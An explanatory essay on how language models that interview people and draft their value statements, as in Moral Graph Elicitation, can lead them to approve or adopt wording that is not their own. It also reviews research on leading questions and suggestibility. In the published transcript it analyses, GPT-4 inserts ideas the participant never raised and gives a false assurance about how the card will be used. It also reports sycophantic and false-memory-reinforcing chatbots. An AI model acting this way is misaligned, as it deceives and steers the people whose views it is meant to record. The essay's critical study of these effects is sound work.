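# Suggestion and endorsement effects when language models draft people's value statements

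## What happens when a language model drafts someone's statement of values?

Some methods for deciding how an AI system should behave begin with an interview. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, asks a member of the public what matters to them in a difficult situation, writes up the answers as a short text, and asks whether the text is right. This text, called a value statement, describes what the person cares about when making a certain kind of choice. The organisers then combine many value statements and use the result to train or instruct an AI system.

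When a language model drafts someone's statement of values, the person's approval is often the main evidence that the statement is theirs and not the model's. But people sometimes approve wording they would never have produced themselves, and wording can also change what they later say or believe. Psychologists and survey researchers have long studied both problems, mostly with memories and opinions, and value statements drafted by a model are a newer case.

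### Why have a model write it?

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly all the funded projects used AI in the process itself, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*. One grant went to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, for a project then called Democratic Fine-Tuning. That project produced Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and test it on 500 Americans.

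Klingefjord and colleagues base their case for drafting on how little people's direct answers reveal about their values. In an earlier exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public submitted and voted on short principles for a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues cite results such as that the AI should be fun and that it should not give advice. Some of these principles look like policies and others like vague aspirations, and a vote for one reveals little about what the voter cares about. One-word values have the same problem. A person who values "honesty" may attend to the limits of the evidence behind a claim, to how a listener could misread it, or to whether the words feel true as they speak. They treat these as different values.

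They want a list of the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice, which they call attentional policies. Only some of these criteria count towards a value. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Being open is only instrumental, because they can't have dinner there otherwise, but intimacy is something the person cherishes. They call criteria like intimacy constitutive, because the person considers attending to them part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

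When asked about their values, hardly anyone answers this way without guidance. People usually offer goals, norms, rules or slogans. *Wisdom moves*, a guide for human interviewers, says that interviewees often do not know what kind of answer the interviewer wants, so the questions have to steer them towards it. A language model can steer hundreds of people in this way. The median participant in the MGE trial finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

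Researchers have also studied written value statements outside MGE. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found that written profiles of people's values help predict differences between individuals that demographic information misses. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people judge a model's account of their values after a month of casual chats rather than a formal interview about values.

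### The interview and the card

An MGE participant first picks one of three contentious questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One is from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one is from the parent of a ten-year-old who will not do his homework, and one asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on January 6, 2021. The participant then says what ChatGPT should consider when it answers.

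The participant then chats with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which improvises its questions but has instructions to draw on four strategies. It usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices guided by the value they are trying to express. If the participant responds with a slogan or a rule, the model can look for the underlying good that the rule is there to protect or make possible. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, gives examples. Advice to talk to a local religious leader may come from a wish that the girl have wise mentors in her life, and "Her body, her choice" may reflect a recognition that people have to live with their own decisions.

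When a participant cannot answer in the abstract, the model can ask for a story about a time they lived by the value or something like it. If no story comes to mind, it can ask whom they admire for embodying the value and what that person would pay attention to.

Once the chat has produced a set of attentional policies, the model is instructed to check that they are constitutive and not merely instrumental. For the parent of the ten-year-old, getting the homework done before dinner would probably fail this check, while the boy's pride in finishing something might pass. A separate prompt (the written instruction a model works from) then turns the policies into a values card, the form a value statement takes in MGE. A complete card from the parenting question reads as follows.

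| Part of the card | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Inspiring Discipline |
| One-line summary | ChatGPT should inspire and instill discipline. |
| Attentional policy | EXAMPLES of discipline that can inspire the user |
| Attentional policy | ROLE MODELS that embody discipline |
| Attentional policy | STRATEGIES for instilling discipline |
| Attentional policy | SENSE OF ACHIEVEMENT that comes from disciplined actions |

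The card is an instruction to a chatbot, although much of the interview concerns the participant's own choices. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a human in the same situation. A participant who approves the card could therefore mean either that it captures what they care about or that a chatbot ought to behave this way.

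Participants can edit the card until they are satisfied with it, and 97% of them got as far as a card. If the software classifies the card the model wrote from a participant's chat as expressing the same value as an earlier participant's card, it substitutes the earlier one. Later steps merge similar cards across participants and rank them by votes on which value is wiser.

Klingefjord and colleagues leave the interview and card-writing prompts out of their paper and refer readers to the project's open-source code. They do explain that the model asks questions until it can confidently put a value into the card format. The model therefore decides when there is enough material for a draft, and the participant judges the draft afterwards. The paper does not specify whether the card-writing prompt tells the model to keep the participant's own words, which would considerably affect how far the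 wording can drift.

The published results are based on little data. In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a run with participants from around the world and 100 questions instead of three, and the 2024 paper mentions work on fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a new, larger collection of values. The closing note for a related fine-tuning project on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, reports no results and refers readers to the Institute's newsletter. The interview kept the same outline from the first plan to the 2024 paper. The main change was to the later comparison of values, where the team added stories written by GPT-4. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* proposes applying the method to disputes over housing policy in San Francisco, where a misdrafted card could affect a local political decision.

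### What an approved card can mean

Suppose a father picks the homework question and types that the boy needs to do as he is told. Ten minutes later, he reads the "Inspiring Discipline" card and approves it. Several different things could have happened in between.

The card may match what he already meant. Perhaps he has always thought that obedience matters because it leads to the satisfaction of finished work, and would have said so himself given some time and a few neutral questions. In that case the content was his, and the model supplied only a format and some tidy phrasing.

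It is also possible that the father approved a card he would not have written. In that case, he cares about his son obeying him, but the card mentions discipline and contains nothing objectionable, so he says yes when the model asks whether it is right. This is an endorsement effect, in which a person approves a statement because someone has offered it for approval, though they would not have produced it themselves. If he were asked again a week later without the card, he would probably talk about obedience.

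Or the interview may have changed what he thinks. He had never connected homework with role models or a sense of achievement, but now he does, and he brings them up himself the following week. This is a suggestion effect, a change in what a person says or believes that comes from wording the interviewer or model supplied. The change need not be bad for him. Most participants said the process had clarified their thinking, which the Institute counts as a benefit, and some of that clarity may well have come from the model's words.

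All of these produce the same record, an approved card. To tell them apart, a researcher would want to know what the father writes or says about his values before he sees any wording from the model, and what he says some time afterwards without the card. MGE stores each participant's opening message, which is close to an unaided statement. But that message responds to a question about ChatGPT, and it is often a slogan, when the interview is meant to find the values behind the slogan. A researcher would therefore expect a gap between the opening message and the card whether the interview went well or badly.

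Taken literally, the phrase "would not have produced" applies to every card, because, according to the paper, almost nobody produces a list of attentional policies unprompted. It is more useful to ask whether the person would have arrived at the same concerns if given time and questions that did not already contain the answer. Nobody can determine that directly from a transcript.

The two effects can also occur in the same interview, and an early suggestion effect can make a later draft look faithful. If the father mentions achievement only because the model brought it up, a card that includes achievement accurately reports his last message, so an auditor who compared the card with the chat would find nothing wrong.

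### Where the model supplies words

The model's wording enters the process at four points, the first of which is the question it asks. Asking what good a rule is meant to protect assumes that there is one. In a footnote to its October 2023 report, the Institute concedes that a rule does not always have a value beneath it, and says that the chatbot then "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". So a participant who arrives with only a rule may still leave with a card about something that was never the basis for the rule.

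The model then paraphrases what the participant has just said. The paraphrase can add a motive or drop a condition. If the participant doesn't correct it, the altered version can shape the next question and eventually the card.

A language model has the most room to shape a person's value statement when it writes the draft. In August 2023, before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* explained that the model writes the text of the cards, and that this text makes it easier for people of different ideologies to embrace the same card. The wording therefore has to appeal to other people as well as represent one person faithfully, and these aims can conflict. The same post says that the Institute does not regard "bad values" such as white supremacy as values at all. When a participant expresses one, the interviewer looks for a more relatable motivation,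 such as protecting one's community, that the participant will agree is their underlying value. The participant may have cared about their community all along, but the interviewer is seeking a particular kind of answer and takes the participant's agreement as the sign that it has found one.

Finally, someone who has just spent several minutes answering questions sees a finished text and is asked to approve it by saying how well it fits. They can agree in a word, but to disagree well they have to work out what is wrong and find better wording.

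The Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 post lists "leading the witness" among the pitfalls, and warns that the model might inspire people with cards "that don't represent their true position", or even implant false values that serve whoever runs the system. A misleading card that wins approval would be an endorsement effect, and an implanted value would be a suggestion effect. *Our Tech*, an undated page by the Institute, says that the chatbot double-checks that it is not "incepting values in people's minds". However, the check that Klingefjord and colleagues describe in the paper tests whether a criterion is merely instrumental, so a criterion that the model introduced can still pass. Their discussion of model bias covers the stories used later to compare values, but not the interview or the cards.

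They do give a reason to think that values cards resist this sort of influence. They argue that a person learns what to attend to only by living according to a value, so a detailed list of attentional policies is harder to fabricate than a slogan. That would be a strong safeguard if participants had to write the list, but in MGE the model writes it. Participants only have to recognise it, which is much easier than writing it if they have never lived by the value. The questions about personal history probably offer better protection, because a participant who describes a real decision gives the model details it could not have supplied.

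## What does a published interview show?

Klingefjord and colleagues print one complete interview in an appendix to their paper. The participant picked the question from the Christian girl considering an abortion, wrote ten messages, and ended up with a card titled "Religious Adherence". They described an episode from their own life during the interview, but almost none of it appears on the card.

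The authors chose a hard case, an interview whose opening reply got the highest rating for ideology of all the replies to the abortion question. They had a language model rate each participant's opening reply from 1 to 5, with instructions to count political slogans, strong judgments about other people's lives and attempts to persuade the reader as signs of ideology. They present the interview as a success because it led from such an opening to a value.

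### From the sacredness of life to religious adherence

The participant begins by telling the girl to do what Jesus would want and not to have the abortion. They write that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that she would be committing murder. The model's paraphrase keeps the sacredness of life but omits the claims about pain, the soul and murder. It also adds the more general idea that the participant believes in "aligning actions according to religious teachings". A similar phrase appears later on the card.

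The model prompts the participant for a story about a decision based on these values. The participant instead gives another argument against abortion: God forbade killing and never said that babies were exempt. The model then changes the subject from life to faith, with a question about what the participant pays attention to in decisions "aligned with your faith" and a request for an example of a difficult decision that their faith guided. None of its questions is about what the sacredness of life means to the participant.

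The participant then describes a time in college when they thought they were pregnant. They were already a Christian, but they would have had an abortion because they were more concerned about themselves. The story does not fit the request, because they never had to make the decision and their faith would not have guided it. The model's reply describes them as "torn between your personal situation and your faith", although they had not mentioned being torn.

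Next, the model asks what the participant pays attention to when they think about that time. This question is about what they notice when remembering, although attentional policies are about choosing. The participant answers that they have matured in their faith and changed their mind about being pro-choice. From this the model infers that they value "the process of maturation and reflection".

The model then asks which feelings, thoughts or moments stand out, and gets the most detailed answer of the interview. The participant says they think of how others would feel instead of focusing only on themselves. They remember being scared and worried, and say they did not fully consider the outcome of their actions. The model's paraphrase presents all of this as habit, stating that when making decisions the participant pays attention to their fear and worry, considers other people's feelings, and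 reflects on the full outcomes. The participant had said the opposite about outcomes, at least for that episode. They may have learned from it and now reflect on outcomes, but that is the model's inference, which the participant neither confirms nor corrects.

### Two rounds of closed questions

From here until the card appears, the model asks only yes-or-no questions. It asks whether these elements "open up new possibilities" and help the participant towards the right path. The participant repeats both phrases but adds a condition. The elements will open up new possibilities if the participant remembers to look to the Bible, which they say tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. The participant is the first to mention the Bible in the interview. In the next paraphrase, the condition becomes one more item on a list, with the participant consulting "religious texts" in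 addition to considering feelings and outcomes.

The model's next question is whether consulting the Bible makes the participant feel more confident in their decisions and more aligned with their values. The participant says yes and repeats both phrases almost word for word. Experiments on leading questions, most of them about memories rather than values, give reason to be wary of such an answer. It may still be sincere, since the participant had just praised the Bible's guidance without being asked. But it contains no new criterion, and a devout Christian would be unlikely to answer no.

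These questions may be the model's check that the criteria are not merely instrumental. If so, the check is weak, because confidence is a benefit of consulting the Bible, and a person who used it purely as a means to better decisions would also say yes. The question about alignment assumes that the participant already has a set of values in mind, when the interview is meant to find out what they are. The Meaning Alignment Institute also says that its chatbot checks that it is not putting values into people's minds, but no question in this transcript does that.

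### The card and the participant's words

The card's one-line summary is that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. Below it are four attentional policies, which list situations in which religion guides the user's decisions, the loyalty and blessing a person feels when keeping to its principles, actions in line with the user's faith, and the consequences of departing from it. The table compares the card with everything the participant and the model wrote before the card appeared.

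| Idea | Participant | Model, before the card | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as one's religion requires | Yes, in the first message | Yes, as aligning actions with religious teachings | Yes |
| Loyalty | No | No | Yes |
| Blessing | No | No | Yes |
| Consequences | Did not fully consider the outcome of their actions | Reflects on full outcomes | Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs |
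| Sacredness of life | Yes | Yes, once | No |
| How others would feel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembered fear and worry | Yes | Yes, as a habit of attention | No |
| The Bible | Yes, as the source of guidance | Yes, also as "religious texts" | No, only religious beliefs and principles |

The card's general theme comes from the participant, whose first sentence was about doing what Jesus would want, but most of the details do not. Loyalty and blessing appear nowhere in the chat before the card. The model may have made them up when it wrote the draft, or the software may have substituted an earlier participant's card for the new one. It is unclear from the transcript which happened. Either way, the participant had to judge words that did not come from their own answers.

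The title should not count for much, because in a talk about the method, Klingefjord and colleagues describe a card's title and description as generated and "not super important", and tell the audience to look at the attentional policies. But the policies also mention loyalty and blessing, and the gaps are in them too. The policy about situations where religious beliefs guide decisions also has no example behind it, since the participant described only one decision, and their beliefs would not have guided it. In *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, co-author Joe Edelman explains that he looks for values in people's behaviour as a way of "reality checking" them. Here, the behaviour the participant described did not support the value, or at best showed that they had changed since college, and the card does not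 reflect that.

Some of the omissions are by design. Edelman says in the same episode that people often reject a value in its usual political wording but accept it once someone rephrases it. He agrees with the host that the rephrasing removes the conclusion, such as whether abortion is acceptable. On this view, a card should not include "don't do it". Omitting the sacredness of life is harder to justify, because it is a reason for the conclusion. It also seems to meet the paper's own definition of a value, since the participant treats life as something to honour for its own sake. The best defence of omitting it is that the participant had not attended to it in the one personal choice they described, but the same reasoning would exclude religious adherence.

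A card closer to the participant's words might have listed whether an action would end a life that is sacred to God, what the Bible says about the situation, how other people would feel, and which outcomes a frightened person could overlook. Fewer people would accept that card, and the Meaning Alignment Institute wants cards with broad appeal. "Religious beliefs" appeals to many more people than "the Bible", but in this interview the broader phrase caused the only open disagreement.

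### How the participant approved the card

The model presents the card with an invitation to make changes and a question about whether it accurately reflects what the participant values and what they would like ChatGPT to pay attention to. The question combines a description of a person with an instruction for a chatbot, and the participant has different answers to the two. The model's summary blurs the difference further because it refers to "your religious beliefs", while the card refers to "the user's religious beliefs", meaning those of anyone who talks to ChatGPT.

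The participant replies "Yes exactly", then adds the condition that the person has to be a Christian. Encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate the participant's own. This is a clear request for a change, and a few extra words on the card would have met it.

The model leaves the card unchanged and replies that the condition is unnecessary because the card is specific to the participant's personal values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". Asked whether they would be satisfied with the card as it is, given this explanation, the participant says no and repeats that they cannot encourage anyone to follow a false religion.

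The model's next, narrower question is whether the card accurately reflects the values the participant would want ChatGPT to consider, if they focus only on their own interactions with it. The participant answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The transcript ends with a message from the model thanking them for submitting their value. Klingefjord and colleagues print no revised card, although they say participants can keep editing until they are satisfied.

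The model's assurance does not match the project's purpose. The interview opened by asking for help deciding how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's. The Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the trial gives the goal as "one fine-tuned model" that works across ideological groups and cultures. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise want to combine people's values into a single training target, and mention separate personalised models only as a possible fallback for conflicts that no shared value can resolve. GPT-4 may have improvised the assurance to answer the objection. Either way, the participant agreed to the card after hearing a false account of how the organisers intended to use it.

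The method can limit where a value applies, because it ties votes about which value is wiser to a context, such as advising someone in distress. The girl in this scenario is a Christian, so a suitable context could have preserved the participant's condition. But contexts describe the conversation ChatGPT is in and do not confine a card to the person who approved it. Klingefjord and colleagues also want cards to carry over to new situations. They report as a good sign that participants chose cards written for other scenarios 38.3% of the times they saw them, compared with 38.2% for cards from the participants' own scenario.

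So the participant accepted the card only for themselves and fellow Christians, but its text covers users of every religion. Applied to a Muslim user, the card would have ChatGPT do what the participant had called a violation of their faith. A reader who saw only the card and the final "yes" could not tell this.

### How much one transcript can prove

The interview also contains evidence in the method's favour. The participant plainly objected twice, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever one is offered, cannot explain the whole exchange. They told a chatbot about a pregnancy scare and a change of mind on abortion, which a survey asking whether they were pro-life would have missed. They also said the card was exactly right before raising their condition, and their later objections were about whom it should apply to, not whether it described them. Loyalty and blessing may well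 be feelings they recognise. They never questioned either word, although nobody asked about them separately.

The transcript fits an endorsement effect for the words "loyalty" and "blessing" better than a suggestion effect. After seeing the card, the participant doesn't mention either again. They do reuse the card's verb "adhere", but to explain what they object to. Their last messages return to the subject of true and false religion, in their own terms. We don't know whether the card changed how they thought about their faith a week later.

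The card may have had little direct influence on any model, because the training methods that Klingefjord and colleagues propose give priority to the highest-ranked value in a context. In the part of the results about religion, which included the card, participants' votes favoured another value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", which has ChatGPT consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. The researchers say that the participant's card substantially reduced ideology and that the winning value reduced it further. But someone who believes that the Bible has an answer for just about any circumstance might see the emphasis on personal conscience as a further departure from what they said. The paper does not report whether this participant endorsed the winning value.

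One interview also cannot show how often any of this happens. An opening reply with the highest ideology rating probably needed more steering than most, and a participant who started with a personal story might have received a card much closer to their words. But the authors chose this transcript to illustrate the method working, so they presumably did not consider it a failure. The Meaning Alignment Institute says that an outside group could audit how chats become values. Such an audit could take a random sample of interviews and record, for each line of each card, whether the participant said it first, the model said it first, or it first appeared on the card.

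## Do an interviewer's questions and paraphrases change what people report?

They can, at least when people report what they saw or heard. In the best-known experiments, people watched a film or heard a story and then answered questions about it, so the results concern memories, not value statements. But a model that interviews someone about their values also chooses the words of a question, reacts to the answer, and sometimes asks again, much as the questioners in those experiments did.

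### One verb in a question

*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) defines a leading question as one whose form or content suggests the answer the questioner wants or leads the witness to it. Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident in writing and answered questions, including how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. Nine students were asked the question with the verb "hit", and the rest with one of four other verbs. The average estimate was 40.8 mph with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted".

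The real speed influenced the estimates much less. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a 20 mph crash and 36.1 mph for one of the 40 mph crashes.

Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student who was hesitating between 30 and 40 mph might have chosen between them based on the verb, with no change in what they remembered. Or the verb might have changed the memory itself. Both would be suggestion effects, but only the second changes what the person believes.

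In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film of a crash involving several cars. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. They did not ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later, all the students answered the question "Did you see any broken glass?" There was none in the film. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those who had not been asked about speed. The "smashed" group had also given higher speed estimates, but this explains only part of the gap. Among students with similar estimates, those who had heard "smashed" were still more likely to report glass, by about 12 percentage points on average. Loftus and Palmer concluded that the students had combined what they saw with information from the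 question into one memory.

Asking about speed with the verb "hit" caused almost no distortion compared with asking no speed question, so the distortion came from the loaded verb and not from asking. The verb affected the students' answers even though they had described each accident in their own words before they reached the critical question. Recording an unaided statement first lets a researcher detect a later change, but it may do little to prevent one.

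### Asking again after a "no"

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson designed a scale that separates two ways of giving in to an interviewer. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* describes the procedure for its second version. The interviewer reads out a short story, asks the person to recall it, waits 50 minutes and then asks 20 questions, 15 of them leading. One is "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?", which implies that he grabbed one or the other. The interviewer then tells the person that they have made some mistakes, asks them to be more accurate, and repeats the questions. The Yield score is the number of leading questions the person accepts in the first round, and the Shift score is the number of answers they change in the second.

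Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, tested 560 students online and found that Yield and Shift formed separate factors. Yield and Shift also have different causes. Baxter, Charles and colleagues (2012), in *The relative influence of leading questions and negative feedback on response change*, combined negative or neutral feedback with leading or non-leading questions. The feedback affected how many answers people changed, while leading wording had no significant effect of its own. Bain and Baxter (2000) tested 56 people and found more Shift with an abrupt interviewer than with a friendly one, although the interviewer's manner may have little effect on people's first answers.

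An interviewer who avoids leading questions can still change people's answers by signalling that their first answer was wrong. Asking again can send that signal without explicit criticism, particularly when the interviewer needs a "yes" to finish. The interviewer then repeats the question only after a "no", which pushes people only toward "yes". The model in the published MGE interview asked for approval again after an objection, a far milder form of this pressure than telling someone they have made mistakes.

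Recent AI interviewers also repeat themselves. In *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), five of these systems interviewed 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work. Repetitive questioning was the most common failure in the transcripts that participants rated lowest. Some systems repeated a question when they did not get a sufficient answer. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question", and said the answer was still no. If someone had given in and changed their answer, the repetition would have been the only sign of a problem in the transcript.

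### From memories to values

Gudjonsson and Clark proposed that people accept a suggestion only under three conditions, which *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* lists as uncertainty, trust in the interviewer and an expectation of success. An interview about values can easily meet all three. Hardly anyone has a list of attentional policies ready, a volunteer has little reason to distrust the interviewer, and a question about what they attend to implies that they should be able to answer. In Gudjonsson and Clark's account, people can also resist by answering "don't know", but this is harder in MGE, where the language model keeps asking until it has enough for a card.

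The main difference from the eyewitness research is that a value statement can't be checked against a record. When a student reported broken glass, anyone could watch the film again and see that there was none. If a father says after a suggestive question that he cares about his son's sense of achievement, he may have gone along with the question, or the question may have helped him notice something true, and nobody can look up which.

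Researchers can still measure influence without knowing the right answer. The first crash experiment did not depend on the true speeds, because it compared groups that had heard different verbs. Survey researchers use the same design for attitudes, which have no record to check against. In a well-known result, fewer people say the government should "forbid" something than say it should not "allow" it, although the two amount to the same policy. For values, a researcher could interview similar groups of people with questions that mention different considerations, and compare the cards. A difference would show that the wording had an effect, but not which set of cards was more faithful.

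The effect may also differ in size when people are stating their values. The speed of a car in a film is hard to judge and matters little to the viewer, whereas people have often thought about their religion or their children for years. A model would probably struggle to talk a devout person out of their faith, but it might more easily add a third or fourth item to a card if the person has no settled view and the suggestion sounds reasonable.

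### A chatbot that agreed with witnesses

Fifty years after the crash experiments, Elizabeth Loftus helped test whether a chatbot could have similar effects (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*). The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

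One group answered questions in a written survey, one answered a scripted chatbot, and one answered a chatbot that used a language model to respond. The researchers instructed the last chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, the chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably captured the car, and praised their attention.

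| Group | False memories out of five, same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The misleading questions alone doubled the number of false memories in the survey group. Asking the same questions in a chat made no significant further difference, but the agreeing replies did. People who had talked to the generative chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and they were still more confident a week later. By then the control group had made more errors, so the generative chatbot group had less than twice as many false memories as the control group, down from more than three times as many.

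The generative chatbot's result is an upper estimate for an ordinary interviewer, because the chatbot used a 2024 model, people believed it was a police chatbot, and it was instructed to praise false answers. The comparison between the two chatbots is more useful because it separates the effect of a question's wording from the effect of the reaction to the answer. An interviewer can introduce an idea in one message and confirm it in the next, and in this experiment the confirmation had its own effect.

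### How AI interviewers ask questions

Researchers who use models for ordinary interviews usually instruct them to stay neutral, and an early comparison suggested that models follow some of these instructions better than human interviewers do. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) coded every interviewer turn in eleven interviews about politics, five conducted by GPT-4 Turbo and six by students. The AI interviews averaged 72 breaches of the guidelines and the human ones a similar 64. The students committed 75 percent of the breaches that involved suggesting an answer, while the model committed 67 percent of those that involved judging one, usually by praising it, as when it called a definition of politics "quite insightful". Eleven interviews are too few for a firm conclusion, and the students were not professional interviewers.

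In *Can AI interview?* (2026), a randomised comparison with 41 university students, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues found that a small language model asked an average of 31 questions per interview, while trained but non-expert humans asked 14. These numbers partly reflect the limit the researchers had set for follow-ups. The median interview took just under half an hour in both groups, and the researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were. Asking more questions gives the model's wording more chances to enter people's answers. Both kinds of interviewer were instructed to avoid leading questions, but the researchers did not measure whether they complied. However, five of the 20 people interviewed by the model used a button to skip questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. People may find it easier to decline to answer a machine, though the researchers could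 not tell why the groups differed.

An AI interviewer may not follow its instructions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, coded 428 turns by a voice interviewer that talked to 15 students about their use of AI tools. It was told to ask one question at a time, but 28.7 percent of its turns with a question contained more than one. It asked for an example or more detail about what the person had just said in only 4.9 percent of all turns. The codes do not identify leading or closed questions. Ivey and colleagues measure leading questions by counting remarks that suggest a desired answer, embed an assumption or steer the participant. On this and their other measures of interviewer behaviour, results with simulated participants strongly predicted results with real ones, so an organiser could compare interviewers on leading questions before recruiting anyone.

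An interviewer that plans ahead can introduce ideas in a less obvious way. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) describes a system that has a language model simulate the next few exchanges, then picks questions that look likely to bring up new themes. In one example, the simulated respondent uses AI to "stress-test my own assumptions". The system's actual question then suggests thinking of AI as a "stress test" for the respondent's reasoning, and the respondent answers that they treat it as "a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". The paper presents this exchange as an example of exploring an emergent theme, which it defines as one that the participant introduces, but the phrase came from the system's own prediction.

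The respondent was also a language model, playing a person who does legal work, and it may have been more likely than a human to repeat the phrase. But SparkMe used the same planning in interviews with human workers, and experts in qualitative research rated its probing and responsiveness higher than a rival system's. Good probing builds on what the person has said, and a model can do that most easily by guessing what the person would have said next.

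If an AI interviewer led respondents even slightly, it would affect many people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, then used it to interview tens of thousands of Claude users across 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. If the interviewer's wording changed the answer of one respondent in fifty in the larger study, it would affect about 1,600 people.

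### The paraphrase as a statement that stands

Unlike a leading question, an interviewer's paraphrase like "it seems like you value discipline" doesn't call for an answer, and the interpretation stands unless the person objects. To object, they have to notice that the paraphrase differs from what they said, decide that the difference matters, and correct it instead of answering the next question.

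A paraphrase may add only a little to what the respondent said. In Wuttke and colleagues' example of active listening, a respondent praised a democracy for being less corrupt than other countries, "like the recent election in Russia". The model paraphrased this as a contrast between Western democracies and "less transparent elections elsewhere", adding the word "transparent" and replacing Russia with "elsewhere". It then immediately asked about the bad side of democracy.

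In a conversation that Zhang and colleagues print, a student said that companies might use AI to produce data and to train new employees in simulations. The model replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes and even improve accuracy", although the student had mentioned neither. Later the student said that the responsibilities of some jobs would change, perhaps not for the better. The model answered "you're right" and added that this could affect how many roles are needed, which the student had not said. Zhang and colleagues distinguish praising a contribution from endorsing a position the person has not settled on, and found that the model did both, often in the same turn. None of the 15 participants called this disruptive, though one thought the model had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

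It is hard to tell from the published counts how often paraphrases add something to what the person said. Zhang and colleagues classed 7.0 percent of turns as paraphrases of the person's answer, but did not separate faithful ones from those with additions. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) likewise puts restating and interpreting in one category, so "You said you just left your job" and "You must be terrified" both count as paraphrasing.

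Counsellors distinguish paraphrases that restate what a client has just said from those that add to it, and they have a good reason for using both. In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling meant to help people find their own reasons to change, both are called reflections. Under the coding rules in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), a simple reflection adds little or no meaning. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) defines a complex reflection as one that adds depth, insight or new meaning. The idea is that someone who hears their thought in slightly different words can take it further, or realise that it is not quite what they think. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for interviewing pupils,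 recommends echoing what someone has said, especially as if to check one's understanding, because this invites them to keep talking. Zhang and colleagues' participants also took paraphrases as the sign that the model was listening, but found its stock acknowledgements hollow.

These are definitions, advice and impressions, and they do not test whether the elaboration that follows is the person's own. Counselling also has a different aim from an interview meant to record what someone already values. A client may have got what they came for if they leave with a new thought about their drinking, even if it began with the counsellor, but in the interview a reflection that prompts a new thought could make the record less accurate. The classroom manual raises a similar concern about interviewers who start to act like teaching assistants, because their recordings contain more information about the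 interviewer's knowledge than about anything under study.

The effect of a paraphrase depends largely on whether the interviewer checks it with the participant. The human interviewers in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) followed a paraphrase by asking "Is that a fair interpretation?" and encouraged people to correct them. In the examples from Wuttke and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, the model moved on without checking, and a participant's silence after that is weak evidence of agreement. Ivey and colleagues noticed that people who disliked a question often said nothing to the AI interviewer and reported it afterwards. Simulated participants tended to object openly, so a developer who tested paraphrases only on them would probably expect more corrections than real people make.

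### When the assistant agrees with everyone

If agreement strengthened false memories, it might also move opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with 200 people, who each discussed three policies with an AI assistant: stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The four assistants ran on the same model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic (to agree with users and flatter them) and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. Participants rated their opinion and their confidence before and after each discussion.

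Opinions changed in about 37 percent of discussions, ranging only from 35.7 percent with the mildly sycophantic assistant to 38.9 percent with the strongly sycophantic one. No group rated the policies twice without talking to an AI, so the experiment cannot show how many of these changes the conversations caused. In separate tests, even the assistant without special instructions sided with the user's stated view between 72 and 80 percent of the time, when 50 percent would have been even-handed.

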